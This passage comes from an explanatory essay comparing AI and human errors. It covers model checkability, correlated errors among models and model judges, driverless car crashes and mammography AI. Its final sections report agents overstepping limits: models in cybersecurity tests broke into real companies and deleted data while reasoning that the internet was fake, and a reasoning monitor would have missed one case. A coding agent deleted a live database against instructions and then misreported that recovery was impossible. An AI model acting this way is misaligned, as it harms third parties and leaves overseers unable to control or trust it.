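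None of these experiments asked the same people to check human answers too. Someone with no training in physics might do no better than 59% when checking explanations written by confident but fallible physicists. So although the results are good evidence that lay people check AI answers poorly, they are weak evidence that AI errors are harder to spot than similar human ones.

Human experts do sometimes give their checkers more help. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked experts and 15 models to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and to rate how predictable each result was. The experts were right about 20% of the time, and the models between 14% and 26%. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on the most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever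 rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' ratings to decide which predictions to act on, while the models' ratings would be almost useless. (Some models' calibration is much better on other tasks, such as estimating lifespans.)

### Can people learn where a model fails?

In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues taught people where GPT-3.5 tended to fail, but this didn't improve the answers people gave with its help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) suspected that the quality of those answers was the wrong measure, since people can know that a model is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer. They repeated the experiment but asked participants whether they would use the AI for each question.

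After the teaching, 18 of the 20 participants were better at anticipating the model's failures, and the average improvement was large. The effect varied a lot by subject:

| Subject of the question | Accuracy before teaching | Accuracy after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

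In the subjects where people got worse, they seem to have applied the lessons to questions that the lessons didn't fit. The lessons might also mislead people on new kinds of task, which the study didn't test. Participants answered the same 20 questions before and after the teaching, and the study had no untaught group for comparison.

Teaching people to foresee a model's errors also requires the errors to fall into patterns, and better models may have fewer patterns. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for skills on which a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. One pattern is easier to remember than five, as the researchers point out, but a user who avoided those problems would still be exposed to nearly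 89% of GPT-4o's errors. Sorting the problems differently might reveal more patterns.

Little direct evidence shows that experienced users predict AI failures better. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites a study of a cooperative game in which players who judged an AI agent's abilities more accurately won more often. Accurate judgment therefore helps, but this doesn't show that experience produces it. The data science students with more technical experience gave the AI clearer context and broke tasks into parts, but that shows skill in using AI, not in predicting its errors. Kelly's participants mostly stopped learning after about six rounds, even though they received exact scores, which ordinary users never get.

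### Tools that forecast failure

A company could ask the model to predict whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that most models did this better than chance, but all were overconfident, and newer and larger models were generally no better at picking out the tasks they would fail. Rejecting low-confidence answers can also remove many valid ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers.

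Another approach is to analyse the task. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o follow written instructions to rate each question on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. Most of the scales measure how much the question demands of an ability, such as logical reasoning, or a field of knowledge, such as natural science. The others measure how long or unusual the question is. A further rating measures how hard the answer is to guess.

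The researchers then ran 15 models on 16,108 questions and trained a simple program to predict each model's successes from the ratings alone. For example, if a question requires level 4 logical reasoning and the model usually fails above level 2, the program predicts failure, and the ratings point to logical reasoning as the cause.

The table gives the average score for telling successes from failures. Its last column applies that score to the company in the earlier example, which had 150 failures among 10,000 tasks, if it checks the riskiest tenth or so. (The calculation assumes that the risk ratings of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.)

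| Questions to be predicted | Score | Failures caught, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 82 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 73 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 56 |

Looking for hedged answers would have caught 37 failures for slightly more checking, so this is a clear improvement, and most of the improvement holds on new tasks. The company should probably expect less, though, because the 20 benchmarks range from simple date questions to olympiad mathematics, and failures are easier to predict in such a mixture than among tasks of similar difficulty.

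The decline on new benchmarks was mainly in reasoning models, whose scores fell by 0.05 to 0.11. The researchers think this is partly because the test questions included too few that such models find very hard. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found, however, that the decisions of the most capable models were easier to predict from the probabilities they stated, even in new domains. This result concerns whether models act on their beliefs, which can be consistent and still wrong.

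#### Failures too rare to appear in testing

A failure that occurs once in 50,000 requests will probably not appear in a test of 1,000, but it will occur often in a product that handles millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks before release. For each test request, the researchers measure the probability *p*, however small, that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then track how the highest *p* rises as the number of requests increases. In their data, −ln *p* for this worst request shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

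Suppose the worst of 100 requests triggers the failure 0.01% of the time, and the worst of 1,000 does so 0.1% of the time. If *p* is the probability of failure, −ln *p* has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. If every further tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by 0.75 again, it will be 5.2 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 3.9 for the worst of 100,000. That last request would trigger the failure about 2% of the time, although nothing like it appeared in the test.

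Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. They mostly studied requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, along with choices such as seeking power, so how well the method would work for honest mistakes is uncertain. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, so the method remains untested on kinds of task that the testers didn't include.

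Testers also have to specify a failure before they can measure its probability. If someone had suspected that KataGo overlooked large rings of stones, a similar method might have helped to estimate how often this would make it lose, but it would not have helped anyone discover the weakness.

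## Do copies and rival models make the same mistakes?

A failure that testers miss does more harm if every copy of a system has it, and even more if rival systems have it too, because people then can't catch it by checking one system's answer against another's.

Second opinions help because people's errors are partly independent. If two doctors each miss 10% of tumours and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 1%. If they always miss the same tumours, the second doctor is no help. The mammogram study showed that real doctors are somewhere in between.

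Independence also determines how errors add up. Suppose 1,000 clinics each see a patient with the same rare disease, and each clinic's expert has a 5% chance of misdiagnosing it. If the experts err independently, about 50 patients get the wrong diagnosis, give or take 7. Now suppose every clinic relies on the same AI model, and there is a 5% chance that the model systematically misdiagnoses the disease. The average is still 50 wrong diagnoses, but there is a 95% chance that no clinic gets it wrong and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do.

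Over 20 such diseases, the experts would make about 1,000 errors, and so would the model on average. A patient misdiagnosed by one expert could try a second clinic and get the right diagnosis there 95% of the time. The model's errors would probably all concern one or two diseases, and patients with those diseases would get the same wrong answer everywhere. The clinics would have little reason to suspect it, since they would all agree. (On the other hand, once somebody finds the error, one update can correct it in every clinic.)

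### Do rival models fail on the same questions?

Buying from several companies could protect the clinics only if the companies' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and found correlated errors, which are mistakes that several systems share more often than chance would produce. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

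Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than chance because question writers include tempting wrong options, which people choose too. The answer format can also produce some agreement. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern shared by 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, although this result depended on one very small model.

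Neither objection explains why the more accurate models agreed more often. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared a wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company added only 2 points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a stricter version of error consistency. Their measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice. If two models give the right option average probabilities of a1 and a2, and each question has n options, the agreement expected by chance is

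c_exp = a1·a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2) / (n − 1)

Two models that are each 70% accurate on questions with four options would agree 52% of the time by chance (0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52). If they actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. This is probably not mainly because better models have only the trickiest questions left to get wrong, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

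Those models date from early 2025 or before. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 newer and older models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems with no answer options. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. An invented example with three models and four problems shows how pairs can mislead:

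| | A fails on | B fails on | C fails on | All three fail on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| Second case | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | None |

In both cases, each model fails half the time and each pair shares one failure, as we would expect if their errors were independent. But in the first case no model can solve problem 1, so choosing among their answers can't produce a correct one. Seventeen shared failures is a small number, and any mistakes in the answer key would count against every model. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the hope that some model will always get it right.

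Even when one model answers correctly, the others can outvote it. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions about Colombian law, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%.

### When one model checks another

Developers often have one language model grade or monitor another, because people are slow and miss many wrong answers. The check fails when both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If the models accept shares p1 and p2 of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

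false agreement = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both accept 10.4% of false claims (0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16), compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Choosing a less similar checker, with a correlation of 0.3, reduces this only to 8.8%. Halving both models' error rates while the correlation stays at 0.4 reduces it to 4.6%.

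The measurements fit this arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights, from five families, on claims such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". They also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal numbers to judge whether a claim is true. Pairs of models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time in their outputs and 9.1% of the time according to the probes. Nearly all of this drop came from the probes' higher accuracy. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the output errors (0.28 compared with 0.25), so using probes did not make the judgments from different models more independent.

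Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, it rose slightly. (The models judged fixed claims without reasoning first, so a checker that reasons about another model's work might do better or worse.)

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that 61 is smaller than 72, they share an error, because the claims contradict each other. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, only someone who knows the right answer can tell that they are wrong.

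A model that grades answers can also favour models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Across all nine graders, models more similar to the grader got higher marks, even after adjusting for accuracy.

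Larger panels help less than their size suggests. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly this many independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges like them could not raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

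The panel was no better than its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), however, 21 judge set-ups together beat every individual judge, even though they were worth only 2.6 independent votes.

### How much does one model vary?

A model can also disagree with itself. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, the part that recurs, and variance, the part that changes from run to run:

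average squared error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10:

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 every time | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 11 or 15, equally often | 9 | 4 | 0.31 |

The first two models have the same average error. Running the second several times and averaging its answers would remove most of its error, but doing the same with the first would not help.

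In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, adapting the formula to each. The models generally attempted each task at least 30 times. The longer they reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that varied between attempts. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts varied more, although they were about equally accurate. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

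The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors stayed about as inconsistent or became more so, and that trend was noisy. A critical post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. In a reply, one of the researchers says the relation to size is complex but the finding about length is extremely robust. They also revised their summary to clarify that error-incoherence is a proportion and does not measure how often a model fails.

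That distinction matters for estimating harm. A model with one recurring error and ten that vary has higher error-incoherence than a model with 1,000 of each, but it is much safer.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the finding about length may reflect the questions. Longer reasoning may make more of the answer options seem plausible, whichever model produces it. This would weaken conclusions about how models work, but users would still have reason to distrust a single answer that took unusually long.

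No direct replication on newer models seems to exist, and the nearest test gave partly opposite results. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

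The two results are compatible, because Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning. Reasoning may remove many scattered errors and leave the persistent ones, even if the longest attempts still vary most. In Kohli's panel, step-by-step reasoning also raised the correlation between the judges' errors, from 0.39 to 0.46.

Variation between runs matters most when a model takes actions rather than only answering questions. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that agents operating a computer succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, then, they succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so one successful run did not guarantee that the next would work.

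### Unpredictable from run to run, but alike

A model's errors can vary from run to run even if it makes some of the same mistakes as its rivals. Suppose models A and B each handle the same 1,000 cases. On 30 of them, both always give the same wrong answer. On another 80, each attempt by either model has a one in four chance of failing, independently of all other attempts. Each model makes about 50 errors per run, including the same 30 every time and about 20 among the other 80 cases that vary between runs.

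| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Run A three times and take the majority answer | About 42 errors remain |
| Run A very many times and take the majority answer | 30 errors remain |
| Compare one run of A with one run of B | Reveals 15 of A's 50 errors |
| Compare A with a person who errs independently on 5% of cases | Reveals about 47 of A's 50 errors |

A's behaviour is hard to predict because it can fail on 110 cases, and most of those failures appear in some runs but not others. Yet B is no better as a second opinion than another run of A, as either would reveal 15 errors. Rerunning A and comparing it with B can both reveal the errors that vary, but neither reveals the shared ones.

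### Are human experts more independent?

Human experts also share errors, and sometimes nearly all of them are wrong together, because they learn from the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. For decades, many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which increased the risk of cot death. But an expert's judgments also vary, for example when they are tired, and experts differ from one another because they have trained in different places and seen different patients.

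What evidence there is suggests that people's errors are less correlated than models'. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Kohli compared the panel of models with groups of ten people on three sets of questions:

| Questions | Nine models are worth | Ten people are worth |
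|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.2 votes | 5.8 votes |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.4 votes | 4.8 votes |
| Explanations of short stories | 2.5 votes | 4.0 votes |

This comparison favours people. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so an error that most people share would count as correct. The ten people were also random draws from the pooled answers, which came from crowd workers, not experts.

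Even a modest correlation makes a large difference to the 1,000 clinics. The average stays at 50 wrong diagnoses, but the typical spread around it grows:

| Correlation between the clinics' errors | Typical spread |
|---|---|
| 0, fully independent | 7 |
| 0.1, roughly like human forecasters | 69 |
| 0.4, roughly like Kohli's models | 138 |
| 1, one model with a systematic error | 218 |

Real experts are therefore much less independent than the first version of the example assumed. If these correlations carried over to diagnosis, replacing the experts with a mix of rival models would about double the spread, and using one model everywhere would roughly triple it. This would still matter in a bad year, but the difference is far smaller than the thirtyfold gap between 7 and 218.

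## What do accidents with deployed AI look like?

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests, in which researchers know the right answers and count every error. Once a system is in use, what the public hears depends on which errors people report, and strange errors attract more attention than dull ones. Suppose a system makes 10,000 errors, of which 100 are bizarre, and the press covers half of the bizarre ones but only 1% of the rest. Readers will see 50 bizarre errors and 99 ordinary ones, and may conclude that a third of the system's errors are bizarre, though only 1% are.

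The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state road safety offices, similarly wants people to judge driverless cars on data from millions of miles rather than on "a single viral video". Driving is the field where this is easiest, because US regulators require companies to report their driverless cars' crashes.

### Driverless cars crash less, and differently

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The taxis drove about 50 million miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024 and had 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. With only 64 crashes, chance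 alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

The reduction varied by city. It was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than people's. The comparison is also limited because, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the cars did not use freeways, where people have 22% of their police-reported crashes, and they often drove empty, which leaves fewer people to injure.

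Waymo's own comparison covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026 and showed 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The table gives the six most common types of injury crash among human drivers.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
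| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

A company has an interest in such figures, but the crash reports are public and the method has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at intersections.

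Driverless cars differ from human drivers in the mix of crashes they have as well as the number. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. In most of Waymo's, another driver probably hit the Waymo car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed federal reports from all operators and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit other vehicles. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Driverless cars might cause some of these crashes by braking unexpectedly, but this can't be a large problem overall, because IIHS found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers.

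These figures show that people and self-driving cars mostly fail in different types of traffic situations. Running off the road and misjudging a gap at an intersection are common human failures, but the cars rarely do either. Crash statistics are much less informative about whether anyone could have foreseen a particular crash.

### Is dusk a weak spot?

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, looked for conditions in which automated cars do worse than people. They matched accidents of automated vehicles with similar ones from a pool of about 35,000 accidents involving human drivers. Highly automated cars had lower odds of an accident than human drivers in most situations, including rain, where their odds were 0.34 times as high. But their odds were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and nearly twice as high during turns.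 The researchers suggest that rapidly changing light and long shadows confuse the sensors.

If this is right, dusk is a good example of a weakness that people could learn to expect. But the evidence is fragile, because the data include accidents but not miles driven, so the method can't distinguish a higher risk at dusk from more driving at dusk. If robotaxis did twice as large a share of their driving at dusk as other cars, dusk would account for about twice as large a share of their accidents, even if their sensors worked perfectly.

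The raw figures also show the opposite pattern, with only 3.5% of the automated vehicles' accidents happening at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of the human drivers'. The 3.5% includes cars with driver assistance, which a person must supervise. Even among the highly automated cars, a human was driving in 72% of the accidents where the car hit another vehicle from behind.

Jang's study has a related result on turning. It found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Jang warns that the two studies address different questions and are not directly comparable. The dusk result is worth testing with mileage data, but I wouldn't base plans on it yet.

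### The car that drove on

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and fled. The impact knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked too late, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

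*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from reports that Cruise commissioned. The software had classified the collision as a side impact. Clearing the road is the right response to many collisions, and the car began to do so even though one of its cameras showed the woman's legs throughout. It stopped early only because a wheel was slipping. The commissioned report concedes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

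Other parts of the accident were less alien. The car had tracked the woman stranded in the next lane, but its software didn't account for the risk that the other vehicle would hit her. Koopman thinks this should have been a warning sign. The report says that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved, which implies that others would not. The human driver in that lane did not brake until after hitting her.

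Cruise had not foreseen the failure. Afterwards, some of its staff still called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic". In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that the flaw could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a month could expect one such collision every ten months to eight years.

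The failure was very easy to recognise. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. People can catch a machine's error in time only if the machine needs their approval before it acts, and this car didn't need approval to move.

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its vehicles and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car where it was. It installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless ones before they returned to service. Electrek notes that Cruise stopped operations in 2023. The driverless cars never returned to service, so the fix was never tested in a driverless fleet on public roads.

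### Robotaxis and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for such buses and then drive past them. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A long-standing feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A new software release changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus sometimes registered as blocking it, and the feature moved the car out of the way.

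People also pass stopped school buses, but the cause here is unfamiliar. A driver who has seen the flashing lights and stopped is very unlikely to then drive past the children out of courtesy to the bus. The failure also spread differently from human bad habits, because one release carried it to most of the fleet in mid-September. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

Shared software lets a company update a whole fleet, but the update may not fix the fault. Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025 and believed the cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that November after the update. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that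 the district had counted 24 violations in all by mid-January.

One of the January violations happened instead because a human safeguard failed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so this is a rare case on the road of people and a machine making the same mistake in the same situation, though for different reasons.

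In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*, 2026). Schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to report the violation, but later changes may have fixed what the first update did not. After the first citations, anyone could foresee that the cars might pass a bus, and the district's cameras made the violations easy to recognise. But nobody could tell from a video which part of the software was responsible, or whether there was more than one cause.

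### What radiologists and AI each miss

In breast screening, researchers can do what is impossible on the road and give people and a machine exactly the same cases. In a Stockholm trial published in 2023 by Dembrower and other researchers, two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a woman, radiologists discussed whether to call her back. The two radiologists had flagged 250 of the cancers found in this way, the AI had flagged 246, and the total was 269. It follows that they divided up like this:

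| Who flagged the cancer | Cancers |
|---|---|
| The AI and at least one radiologist | 227 |
| Only radiologists | 23 |
| Only the AI | 19 |

The AI could replace one of the two radiologists with little loss. One radiologist working with the AI found 261 cancers, slightly more than two radiologists did.

The table leaves out the cancers that all three missed. If the radiologists' misses and the AI's misses were independent, there would be about two of these (23 × 19 / 227). The real number is probably much higher. In another Swedish trial, about 1.8 of every 1,000 women who had the usual screening were diagnosed with cancer before their next one, which would be nearly 100 women in a group this size. Many of those tumours grew later or did not show on the image. But even if only one in ten was visible, the AI and the radiologists would have shared several times more misses than expected by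 chance. This estimate is rough because it combines two trials, but it suggests that cancers that are hard for radiologists to detect also tend to be hard for the AI.

In a 2020 study by McKinney and colleagues, six radiologists read 500 cases that an AI system had also read. The paper shows one cancer that the AI found and all six radiologists missed, and another that all six found and the AI missed. The researchers could not identify a clear pattern in such cases. A radiologist who works with the system can therefore expect it to miss an obvious cancer now and then, but can't predict which one.

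#### Reading together

The other Swedish trial, MASAI, tested radiologists' use of AI in everyday screening. Hernström, Lång and other researchers randomly assigned women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a procedure in which an AI system first rated each mammogram's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk.

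| | With AI | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Women called back without having cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened and did 44% fewer readings. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the difference between 82 and 93 could be chance. Still, this is strong evidence that an AI can improve screening even if it misses largely the same cancers as people do.

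Such trials measure the usual case, in which the AI is right. Dratsch et al. (2023) tested what happens when it is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

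The wrong ratings were plausible, which is probably why they were so hard to recognise. A slightly wrong rating looks like a colleague's opinion. In the earlier study of double reading, the second radiologist did not know the first one's verdict, and an AI system's advice may need the same precaution. If radiologists commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's, a wrong suggestion is less likely to influence them.

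### Agents that took the real world for a test

Software agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, have no equivalent of a crash rate per mile. The public record consists mainly of incidents that companies chose to disclose. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models, and it found a fourth in August.

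All four happened during tests of hacking ability. The models had to find a piece of secret information in a fictional company's computers, and their instructions described a simulation without internet access. By mistake, the test computers were connected to the real internet. The models responded in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database. It noted early on that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then reasoned that it was not. One of its grounds was that the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.
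- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, copied user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It broke into a company's systems, later realised its mistake and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task and finding no way to do so.

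In July, Anthropic judged that the first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, and that the models had "arguably reasonably" believed what they were told. It withdrew that view in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concludes that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards evidence that let them continue. Anthropic also says it should have relied less on the models' statements about their beliefs.

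Two experiments with Mythos 5 support the harsher judgment. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. And when separate copies of the model saw the same evidence without the preceding work, they were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. The model could evidently read the evidence better than it did during the task. (This is a company's assessment of its own product. Anthropic has also given METR access for an independent investigation.)

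Explaining away inconvenient evidence and confusing a drill with reality are both very human errors. On 11 September 2001, when air traffic controllers phoned the US military for help with a hijacked plane, the person who answered asked whether this was "real-world or exercise". That question took a few seconds to settle, whereas the models worked for 10 to 34 hours without a human in the conversation. A person who had to register accounts with real companies to complete an exercise would probably have become suspicious well before the end.

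The failures were hard to foresee in detail. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier models, but it had never tried a hacking test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area. The failures were also hard to detect. The two organisations Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, and the earliest of the four incidents had gone undetected since January.

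A monitoring program that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude, as the model had, that nothing was real. Like the radiologists, the monitor did badly because it saw the other party's conclusion along with the evidence. Other safeguards would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied closely. Anthropic applies these safeguards to its public models but had switched them off for the tests.

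The rate of such behaviour depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic's final search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four, which involved seven runs in total. But very few of the other runs can have given a model the same opportunity. When Anthropic built a simulated copy of the situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. To estimate its risk, a company therefore needs to know how often its agents will meet such a situation.

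#### Deleting the wrong data

Agents have also destroyed data during ordinary work. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of a project run by the software investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no further changes without permission. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored.

People also delete databases by mistake. In January 2017, a tired engineer at the software company GitLab meant to clear a faulty copy of its database but cleared the main one instead, a slip in Reason's sense. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but nearly all the data was already gone, and GitLab lost about six hours of its users' changes.

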